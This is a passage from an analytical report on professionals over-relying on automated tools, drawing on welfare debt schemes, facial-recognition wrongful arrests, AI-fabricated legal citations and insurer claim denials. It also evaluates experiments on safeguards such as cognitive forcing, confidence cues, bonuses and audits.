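A caseworker who misreads a payslip harms one claimant, but the averaging rule in Robodebt could repeat the mistake for anyone with uneven earnings. A second opinion is also less useful when both caseworkers rely on the same tool. If two caseworkers each wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims, and their errors are unrelated, both will refuse the same valid claim only 0.25% of the time. If both follow a tool that wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims, both will refuse the same 5%, and an internal review that uses the same data may repeat the error.

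Using the same method in every case can make a mistake easier to correct once someone admits it. The Australian government had used one unlawful method throughout, so it could refund hundreds of thousands of people without a separate hearing for each. Thousands of unrelated mistakes by individual caseworkers would be much harder to find and correct. Bad asylum summaries are more like those unrelated mistakes, because each one may omit something different.

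Robodebt and MiDAS also moved the work of checking onto the people accused. To use invented figures, if an official needs half an hour to get pay records from an employer, and the person accused needs three hours to find old payslips, wait on the telephone and write a reply, then at 20,000 letters a week the agency saves 10,000 hours and the public loses 60,000. The effort rule counts skipped work as effort saved, so it leaves out the work passed to the accused, who were less able to do it. Officials also no longer had to show that the person owed anything.

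People also lost money before anyone independent had heard their side. Michigan took wages and tax refunds, Australia took Amato's refund, and the Dutch authority stopped benefits while parents still had childcare bills to pay. Someone in this position has to contest the decision with less money, and a debt can lead to missed rent or bankruptcy long before she wins. If the agency had to wait for a hearing, a false accusation would still take up her time and worry her, but she could keep paying her rent.

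People with the least money and organisation had the worst recourse. The humanities organisations had lawyers and won a ruling about a year after losing their grants, while people accused through MiDAS waited about nine years for the settlement. The legal questions differed, so money and organisation may not explain the whole gap. But a casual worker who has moved four times is more likely to trigger an averaging error, and less likely to have her payslips or see the letter about it. An asylum claimant may not speak the language her file is written in, and no refund can compensate her if the government wrongly sends her back to persecution.

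Many such people never complain, which can make the tool look more accurate than it is. An agency that counts appeals will hear mostly from those who understood the decision and could afford to contest it. If 1,000 people receive a false debt and 50 appeal, managers who treat the other 950 debts as correct will underestimate the tool's errors by a factor of 20. They will then see even less reason to pay for checks.

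## Case reports from policing, courts and health insurance

A wrongful arrest can be harder to contest than a mistaken debt, which people can usually dispute from home. The person arrested may have to contest the accusation from jail, where it is much harder to collect the evidence that would clear her.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her with Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool that compares a photo with billions of images scraped from the internet. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that the tool pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away. West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police, a judge signed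 a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

She spent 163 days in custody. The police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) shows where the time went:

| Period in 2025 | Days | Where Lipps was |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 30 October | 108 | Jail in Tennessee, before her transfer to North Dakota |
| 30 October to 5 December | 36 | Jail in North Dakota, before Fargo police learned she was in custody |
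| 5 to 24 December | 19 | Jail in North Dakota, while her lawyer produced an alibi and police interviewed her |

The face match led to the arrest but may not account for all of those days. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in Tennessee also involved an unrelated probation violation. The 36 days came from a different failure, which Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, described: the county had no easy way to tell his department that someone arrested on its warrant was in custody.

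Lipps's bank records cleared her by showing that she was depositing Social Security cheques and buying petrol and cigarettes near her home at the time of the fraud, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother*. Prosecutors told the Fargo detective about the alibi on 12 December, and he, the prosecutors and the judge agreed to drop the charges 11 days later. By then Lipps had lost her home, her car and her dog.

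The simplest check would have been to ask West Fargo police which photo they had searched. The photo came from one of the fake identity cards, but Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance images. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Zibolski pointed out that a person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match to the card could therefore have led police to the wrong woman.

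Detectives could also have sent the surveillance images to the state's intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in facial recognition. They did so only in March 2026, and the centre identified other potential suspects. They could also have checked whether Lipps had been in North Dakota, but her lawyers say they have seen no sign that anyone did. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, her lawsuit also alleges that the detective ignored visible differences, including a tattoo on Lipps's neck that the woman in the footage lacked.

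West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody, because they thought they had too little evidence. Only the other department acted on it, which is unusually good evidence that the match did not compel police to act.

Lipps's lawyers say the detective used the software as "a shortcut for basic investigation". That fits the effort rule, since a few phone calls would have taken him time, while he was unaffected by her months in jail. But his department's mistake about the photos is a competing explanation, because a detective who thinks the software matched the bank's own footage has more reason to trust the result than one who knows it matched a forged card.

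Fargo police have stressed that prosecutors and a judge also found grounds for the arrest. The value of their review depends on what the detective told them, which is disputed. Lipps alleges that the detective presented the match as a positive identification. The city denies this and says investigators also used other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city acknowledges that the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training on it.

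Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026 and is seeking $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case. Her allegations about the detective remain unproven, but Zibolski's admissions do not depend on the lawsuit. Police can still refile the charges, and one of her lawyers said they have never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

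### Other wrongful arrests after face matches

In April 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) listed the 14 people in the United States whom the ACLU knew police had wrongly arrested after a false match. By September, the highest count was "at least 16", from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policing research group.

Both figures are probably too low, because cases can take years to surface. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, spent six months in jail after her arrest in June 2021. Nearly five years passed before the ACLU added her to the list. People arrested in 2025 and 2026 may not appear on it until the 2030s.

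Her case also shows how a facial recognition match can reach police without a warning that it came from software. Someone had impersonated customers at Maryland banks. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and a person on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect elsewhere. Officers there did not know to discount the identification as a software match. According to the ACLU, the police then did not mention the software when they applied for a warrant.

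Other investigators had clear warnings, but these evidently did not stop all of them from over-relying on the output. Yu and Wessler write that police policies and official disclaimers stated that a match was not sufficient grounds for an arrest. The sheriff's office that runs a face database used across Florida goes further and says that its results are never "matches", according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. In Britain, the police inspectorate found that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no follow-up inquiries, according to a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

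Some officers did try to confirm the match, but with a check that was very likely to support it. For at least seven people on the ACLU's list, police showed a witness a photo line-up that included the matched person. The Florida database holds about 40 million photos. If one photo in a million looks enough like the suspect to convince a witness, there are about 40 such photos, and the search is designed to find them. A witness who agrees that the matched person looks like the suspect has mostly confirmed that the software works as intended. A bank statement that places the person in another state is far better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the person looks like.

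In several cases the contrary evidence was easy to see. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, but the suspect was not visibly pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. Officers could have noticed these differences with almost no effort, so saving effort is a poor explanation for ignoring them. Deference to the software is a better one, although an officer who wanted to close the case might also have ignored them.

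An accusation can harm people even if they don't spend months in jail. Robert Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, when police in Jacksonville Beach, on the opposite side of the state, accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's where the suspect was supposedly a regular. He had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out on bond, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but strangers still ask him about them.

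The other man appears only as Nick in The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). Someone took his photos from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Jacksonville deputies ran the photos through face recognition and arrested him at the supermarket where he worked. A judge had signed the warrant, and prosecutors pursued the case. A court ordered Nick to live apart from his two young children, and the case cost him $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped it.

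The software had correctly identified the man in Nick's photos. His case therefore falls outside a strict reading of this report's definition of over-reliance, which requires the output to be wrong. The deputies wrongly assumed that the man in the photos had sent them. A more accurate tool would not have prevented the arrest, but tracing the account that sent the photos could have led the deputies to the real suspect.

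### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety group led by West Midlands Police and Birmingham City Council banned fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The police intelligence report behind the ban described a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other, and West Ham played Olympiakos that day. The false match came from Microsoft's Copilot, as PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reports.

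Anyone could have caught the error in about a minute by looking up West Ham's results. The force took much longer to find out where the error had come from. Chief constable Craig Guildford blamed "social media scraping" when MPs questioned him on 1 December. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that officers had found the match through Google. He corrected this and apologised later that month. If officers had noted in the report which statements came from Copilot, somebody might have checked them before the ban, and Guildford would have known the source of the error when MPs questioned him.

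It is much less clear that the error caused the ban. Guildford said it was one element of an eight- or nine-page document and stood by the rest. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, reported in January 2026 that confirmation bias had affected how the force gathered and presented its evidence. Officers who already wanted a ban had little reason to question a match that helped to justify it. They might well have recommended the ban without Copilot, just as the officials who cancelled humanities grants might have cancelled them without ChatGPT.

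### Invented citations in court

A language model asked to write or edit a legal document can make up the earlier cases that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Over two months in the autumn of 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four felony cases after using generative AI to write or proofread the documents. One concerned a man's petition for release from jail.

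Madison Maxwell oversaw three of the four cases. She had joined the office in July 2024, in her first job after law school. CalMatters' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* describes the sworn declaration she filed in August 2026. In it, she says her supervisor urged prosecutors to use AI, but the office had no policy or training on it. She says she did not know that a language model could cite cases that do not exist. She also says that senior staff had left, which increased her workload and reduced her contact with experienced lawyers, and that junior lawyers worked with little oversight. When she found the mistakes, she says, her supervisor refused to let her report them to the court straight away.

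Maxwell wrote this to argue that the court should not punish her, so she had a reason to blame the district attorney's office. But she also made admissions that don't help her much, blaming some of her mistakes on brain fog from poorly controlled diabetes and saying she still cannot tell which errors were the software's and which were her own. The office did not immediately respond to CalMatters about her claims.

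If her account is true, she had too little time, she overrated the tool, and nobody more senior was checking her work, so several of the rival explanations apply at once. Training could have corrected her belief that the citations were real, but it would not have given her more time.

The district attorney, Jesse Wilson, acknowledged the mistakes in the four cases. His office said that an audit going back 18 months had found no similar pattern elsewhere. California's Supreme Court told a state appeals court to consider a deeper investigation, and in August 2026 the appeals court appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction Wilson. The Nevada County filings are good evidence of a missed check but weaker evidence of harm, because nobody has yet shown that the false citations kept a defendant in jail or changed the result of a case.

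Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of false citations, had found more than 130 cases in California alone by August 2026. Some were in filings by people representing themselves, who are not professionals and may have no easy way to search case law. In 2025, a panel of California judges fined a Los Angeles lawyer $10,000 over a document with more than 20 invented quotations. Since then, judges in the state have fined 19 other lawyers and self-represented people.

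Few outputs are easier to check than a citation. A lawyer can find out within a minute or two whether a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, although she needs longer to confirm that it supports her argument. If the citation is false, she risks a fine and damage to her reputation. The effort rule predicts that most lawyers check, and perhaps most do, because Charlotin's database doesn't include those who find a false citation and remove it. Among those who don't check, some presumably know the risk and take it to save a few minutes, while others, as Maxwell says of herself, don't know there is anything to look for.

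The fine makes up for only part of the harm. The opposing lawyer has to search for a case that does not exist, often at a client's expense, and then a judge or clerk has to do the same. If an argument rests on the false case, the client who paid for it may lose. In a criminal case, the harm can fall on a defendant who chose neither the lawyer nor the software. The California Public Defenders Association argued that courts need to deter prosecutors in particular, because their mistakes are less likely to come to light. A company defending a large civil claim will usually pay someone to read every citation against it, but a public defender with a heavy caseload may not have time to.

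### Denials in bulk at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments against a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents.

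At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. No doctor can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this is rubber-stamping in the sense used here. The review time is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than a high agreement rate would be.

It does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna said the system speeds up payment for routine tests by automatically approving correctly coded claims. The company also said the technology was simple and did not use AI, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it happened after treatment. That last point is fair, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still get the bill.

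One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to cover a blood test that his doctor had ordered to check for a vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden, who was a doctor himself and so better placed than most patients to argue, kept appealing until an outside reviewer decided that the test had been medically necessary. A 2014 Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

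Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including claims that Cigna had broken a promise in its plans that a medical director would decide what care was necessary.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The tool in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, nH Predict, is more like a risk score. When older patients leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, it estimates how many days of care they will need by comparing them with past patients. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, say they paid about $150,000 for his care after the insurer stopped paying.

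UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company said that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules and the terms of the plan.

The news organisation STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that target would have left an employee less than five hours' leeway. Call workers in Allegheny County described similar pressure, but without an explicit number. A 1% target would in effect make the tool's estimate the decision, even if a person signed every denial.

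The lawsuit's most widely repeated figure, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, is an allegation based on the share of denials that were reversed after patients appealed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is very little evidence about the other 9,980, especially since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Private Medicare insurers as a whole also overturned about 82% of appealed denials in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. That is a serious criticism of how these insurers deny care, but it isn't specific to nH Predict.

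A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Automation may have contributed, since the company was automating more of its reviews during that period, but other policy changes could also have raised the rate.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth and let two contract claims go ahead. The company's documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the remaining dispute is partly about whether they did. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The rulings against Cigna and UnitedHealth therefore don't establish that either company wrongly denied anyone coverage.

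Both insurers had a financial interest in wrongful denials, because an insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals. An insurer that expects one patient in 20 to appeal may therefore not want its staff to do more checking than they already do. A police department, by contrast, gains nothing from a wrongful arrest and may be sued for it.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

A well-documented case can show that something happened and how. The dates and admissions in Lipps's case show which check the police skipped, what that check would have required, and what she lost.

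Case reports cannot show how often such things happen. Correct matches rarely make the news, and neither do false ones that a detective discarded after a phone call. Dividing the sixteen reported wrongful arrests over about seven years by the number of police face searches would give a precise-looking rate with no clear meaning, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went unreported and most searches do not lead to an arrest. The rate would be tiny if American police search as often as British police, who run more than 25,000 searches a month on one national database, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*.

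Comparing the counts between professions would be just as misleading. Courts are public, and each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, so a false citation is fairly likely to be discovered. A patient whose claim is wrongly denied may pay the bill without challenging it, and the error may then never be counted.

These cases also don't show that professionals make fewer mistakes without a tool. Police arrested the wrong people long before facial recognition. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reports that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. Without the software, a detective might have arrested nobody for the Fargo frauds, or might have arrested a local woman whom a bank clerk picked out of a line-up. To learn whether face searches lead to more wrongful arrests or fewer,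 someone would have to compare similar investigations with and without them, including investigations that ended well.

The known cases may also make checking look easier than it usually is. At least four people on the ACLU's list lived far from the crimes, so a bank statement or a dated photo could show that they had been somewhere else. If the software had instead falsely matched a woman who lived in Fargo, paid in cash and spent those afternoons alone at home, she would have had no simple way to prove the error. She might now be in prison and missing from any list of false matches.

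## Trials of ways to make people check

A few phone calls could have cleared Angela Lipps, but Fargo police had no written policy on facial recognition that required anyone to make them. To encourage such checks, an institution could make staff think before they see the tool's output, warn them about doubtful outputs, change how it pays or blames them, or give them fewer cases. Under the effort rule, a safeguard should work if it makes checking easier or gives professionals more to lose by skipping it. A safeguard that only asks for more effort leaves them with the same reasons to skip the check.

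### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested what to remove and what to add, and explained how much carbohydrate each swap would cut. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested removing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

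Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of these also warned people when the system was unsure. The forcing designs each put something in the way:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People had to make their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI system was processing the image.

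| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions: removed the one suggested | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

With a forcing design, people followed a quarter fewer wrong suggestions when choosing what to remove from a meal. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people with no AI system.

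Overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests that forcing made people do worse when the suggestion was right. Based on a calculation from the averages, people removed the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy only when a tool is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With the caseworker's tool, which is wrong on 5% of claims, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

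The effort rule suggests why making people wait or decide first might help. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not looking at the photo, and someone who has to decide first has already done the thinking when the advice arrives. The button should help less, because clicking it is quicker than thinking. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their experiment doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

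A 30-second wait on each of 96 claims would take 48 minutes of the caseworker's day. Deciding every claim before seeing the flag would take far longer than she has, so she might enter a careless first answer just to see it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mostly a correlation: people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. Average trust and liking were not significantly lower with forcing, except among people who enjoy demanding thought.

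The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, which would be a problem for an office whose staff vary in this respect. But when the suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy demanding thought and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on the full decision, where accuracy rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Only the first group's gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two groups' gains differed.

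People who enjoy thinking also followed more of the wrong suggestions in the ordinary designs than other people did (77%, compared with 50%). The others more often made a different mistake, so a low rate of following wrong advice can come from carelessness as well as from checking.

Deciding before seeing a tool's advice has had no clear benefit among doctors. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, whether the advice came before or after the first decision made no detectable difference to accuracy. Goh and others asked 50 American physicians to assess a patient with chest pain on video, then to reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4. The physicians were still willing to change their first answers. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first protected them from bad advice.

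Having people decide before they see the tool's output should help most with what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, because it makes people look at the evidence. It should help less with strong automation bias, because a caseworker can follow the procedure fully, reading the insurer's letter and deciding that the claim is honest, and still defer to the tool when it flags the claim.

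### Leaving some of the work to the user

A designer could also hold back part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of this idea. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

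People with partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but more than people with full explanations. This suggests that too little thinking is not the main problem, because partial explanations left people more to think about than full ones and worked less well. The result fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when an explanation made checking easier. A full explanation of a path probably lets people check each link, while a partial one leaves them to work out some links themselves. An office that already has a clear, short explanation of a flag therefore has little reason to hide part of it.

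*AI Help Me Think but for Myself* compares a system that recommends a decision with one that comments on the user's own reasoning. People who used both for investment decisions had slightly better outcomes with the commenting system, but the recommending system took less mental effort and gave them more new ideas. With a commenting system, the caseworker would write down why she thinks a claim is honest or fraudulent before the software responds. This could expose a gap in her reasoning, but it would add to her work on every file, including the many on which the flag is right.

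### A traffic light for doubtful advice

An office could tell staff which cases most need careful thought, instead of asking for more thought about every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of this approach. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

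One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the second group's answers 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on each would have risen by about 15 points.

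In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice lowered scores by about 14 points. The cues might therefore undo about half of that loss, but the comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer model.

Under the trial's registered plan, three language models rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The three models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so only two are independent of the model that wrote the advice.

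Averaging the models' confidence ratings can hide a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. If two models give a recommendation 100% and the third gives it 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. A physician who saw the three ratings separately might want to know why the third was lower.

A false green light would be more dangerous. It appears when all three models give the same wrong recommendation with high confidence, which can happen because they were probably trained on much of the same text. A physician may take their agreement as three independent opinions, much as Agarwal's radiologists treated a tool's prediction as independent of their own view. She would then trust the wrong advice more than she would without the light, and see less reason to check it. The plan reduces this danger by making the green light hard to trigger and keeping the standard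 safety warnings on the screen.

The light may also be less accurate in a clinic than in the trial. The researchers wrote the trial's errors, so no model was rating its own mistakes. In ordinary use, the wrong recommendations would be GPT-5.1's own, and it might well assign them high confidence.

It is also unclear how the cues helped. The physicians who saw the light also saw the accuracy figure, which may have corrected an inflated view of ChatGPT. A physician can also drop a diagnosis because the light is red, without rereading the case, and so rely on a second tool to correct the first. That could still be good for patients if the light is usually right. The light is an attractive safeguard because a physician can read it in a second and see where a longer check is most likely to find something.

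### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tried to change what checking pays. In their model, a worker earns a bonus, θ (theta), for each case she works out alone and gets right. She then accepts the tool's recommendation whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The bonus offsets the caseworker's effort when θ = λ/P_H. She is right 90% of the time and spends 1 unit of effort on a claim, so she would need a bonus of 1/0.9, or about 1.1 units. Her threshold would then rise from 0.80 to 0.90, and she would accept only advice at least as good as her own judgement. A bonus of 2.2 units would raise the threshold to almost 1.00, and she would redo the work of a nearly perfect tool.

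The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify what was in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI system's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose their own from 16 options. All three payment schemes paid at most £1.80.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
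| Extra for solving it alone | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI system's confidence was low |
| Labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve alone, then gave the AI system's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Average number of images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of labels that people accepted, but much of that fall was only apparent. Many people clicked the button to solve an image alone and then entered the AI system's label, and some told the researchers that they did this to collect the bonus. Others may have reached the same answer on their own. If the percentages in the table are shares of all images, final answers matched the AI system's label about 68% of the time without a bonus, 58% with the flat bonus and 52% with the targeted one. An office that paid caseworkers for each "independent review"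 could likewise end up paying for reviews that were not independent.

The targeted bonus did best on images that people judged more accurately than the AI system did. Accuracy on these images was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% without any bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both this gain and the one-point gain in overall accuracy as statistically significant. Both gains are small relative to the differences between individuals (standardised effects of 0.25 and 0.09), and an ordinary comparison with 60 people in each group could not distinguish either from chance. There is much stronger evidence that bonuses change behaviour than that they improve decisions.

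The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the work more mentally demanding. Multiplying images finished by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in the five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. Slower work would be worthwhile if each wrong decision did serious harm, but claimants would wait longer for their payments.

Paying a bonus of this kind requires knowing which decisions were right. Holstein and colleagues think it would be most practical where decisions are logged and their outcomes become known, as in medical diagnosis. It would be harder to use where salaries are fixed or outcomes take a long time to appear, and both are true of the caseworker's office.

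### Holding people accountable

An employer can also make people answer for their mistakes. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students whom they held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes a research programme that included accountability studies with both students and commercial pilots. Unlike with students, added accountability made no significant difference with pilots. The effort rule offers one explanation. Students in a laboratory have almost nothing to lose from an error, so having to justify one gives them much more at stake, while pilots are already responsible for an aircraft. The caseworker is more like the students because she has little to lose from a wrong decision, but she may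 have been reminded of her responsibilities so often that another reminder has no effect.

What people are held accountable for also matters. Monitoring overrides in Allegheny County also held workers accountable, but it made checking less useful to them, because they could get into trouble for acting on what they found.

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions with people who were not doing their own jobs. Buçinca's participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, and Holstein's a median of 12 minutes. The physicians in the traffic-light trial were professionals, but they worked on written cases in a session planned to last 75 minutes, and the pilots flew a simulator. None of these experiments followed professionals through months of ordinary work. A 30-second wait might make someone think on her first day but not by the third week. People could also start to ignore a traffic light,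 or rely on it too much if it is right for months.

### Planted cases and audits of agreements

An office could plant test cases to find out whether a safeguard was still working. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such exercises, in which an organisation deliberately gives people wrong outputs to see whether they notice. Similarly, airport security software projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

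Managers know that the planted output is wrong, so they can calculate the share of wrong recommendations that staff accept. The case should be a fictional claim, so that nobody loses a payment if the caseworker misses the error. Managers should also be careful about judging individuals, because a caseworker who misses three of ten planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

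Planted cases could also give people a reason to check. In the earlier illustration, the caseworker would spend up to 300 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. If her tool is wrong on 2% of claims, catching each error takes 625 minutes, so she does not check, and 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims reach claimants. If the office adds 30 fictional claims with false flags to every 1,000 real ones, and she minds missing those as much as real errors, catching each error, real or fictional, takes about 258 minutes. She then checks every claim, and wrong decisions on real claims fall from 20 to 4 per 1,000.

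This would require about 172 hours of checking for 1,030 claims, or nearly 11 hours for each wrong decision avoided. It would fail if staff learned to recognise the planted claims, or if missing one had no consequences.

Auditing agreements at the same rate as overrides would remove the pressure that unequal blame puts on a caseworker to follow the flag. Suppose auditors reread every override but only one in ten agreements, and the penalty for any mistake they find is the same. The caseworker's expected penalty for wrongly following a flag is then a tenth of that for wrongly overriding one. By the formula for unequal blame, she should override only when she is more than 91% sure (10/11) that the flag is wrong.

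Such audits need large samples, because most agreements are correct. In the first section's example, a reviewer correctly overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations but accepted 30 wrong ones. An auditor who checked only her overrides would find no mistakes. An auditor who checked 100 of her 980 agreements would find about three, and would need nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. Auditors could find more mistakes in the same time by starting with files where staff accepted the recommendation within seconds, such as the claims that Cigna's doctors denied in bulk.

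### Fewer cases, or only the uncertain ones

Neither audits nor bonuses would give the caseworker time to check all 96 of her daily claims. Halving her caseload would give her just enough time to check each claim if she did nothing else, but the office would need roughly twice as many caseworkers.

Extra time alone may not change much. Neither Rosbach's pathologists nor Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers much more often when rushed, and a caseworker who trusts the flag too much could still skip the file with twice as much time. But the experiments limited the time for single answers and did not test weeks of overwork, so they are weak evidence about caseloads.

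Sending people only the cases the tool is unsure about requires fewer checks. Holstein's targeted bonus worked on this principle, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving forcing designs for the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 claims with the lowest confidence. As in the earlier example, the caseworker's check catches 80% of errors but also overturns 5% of correct outputs.

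| Claims she checks | Hours of checking | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The 200 least certain | 33 | 28 | 8 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 167 | 40 | 48 | 58 |

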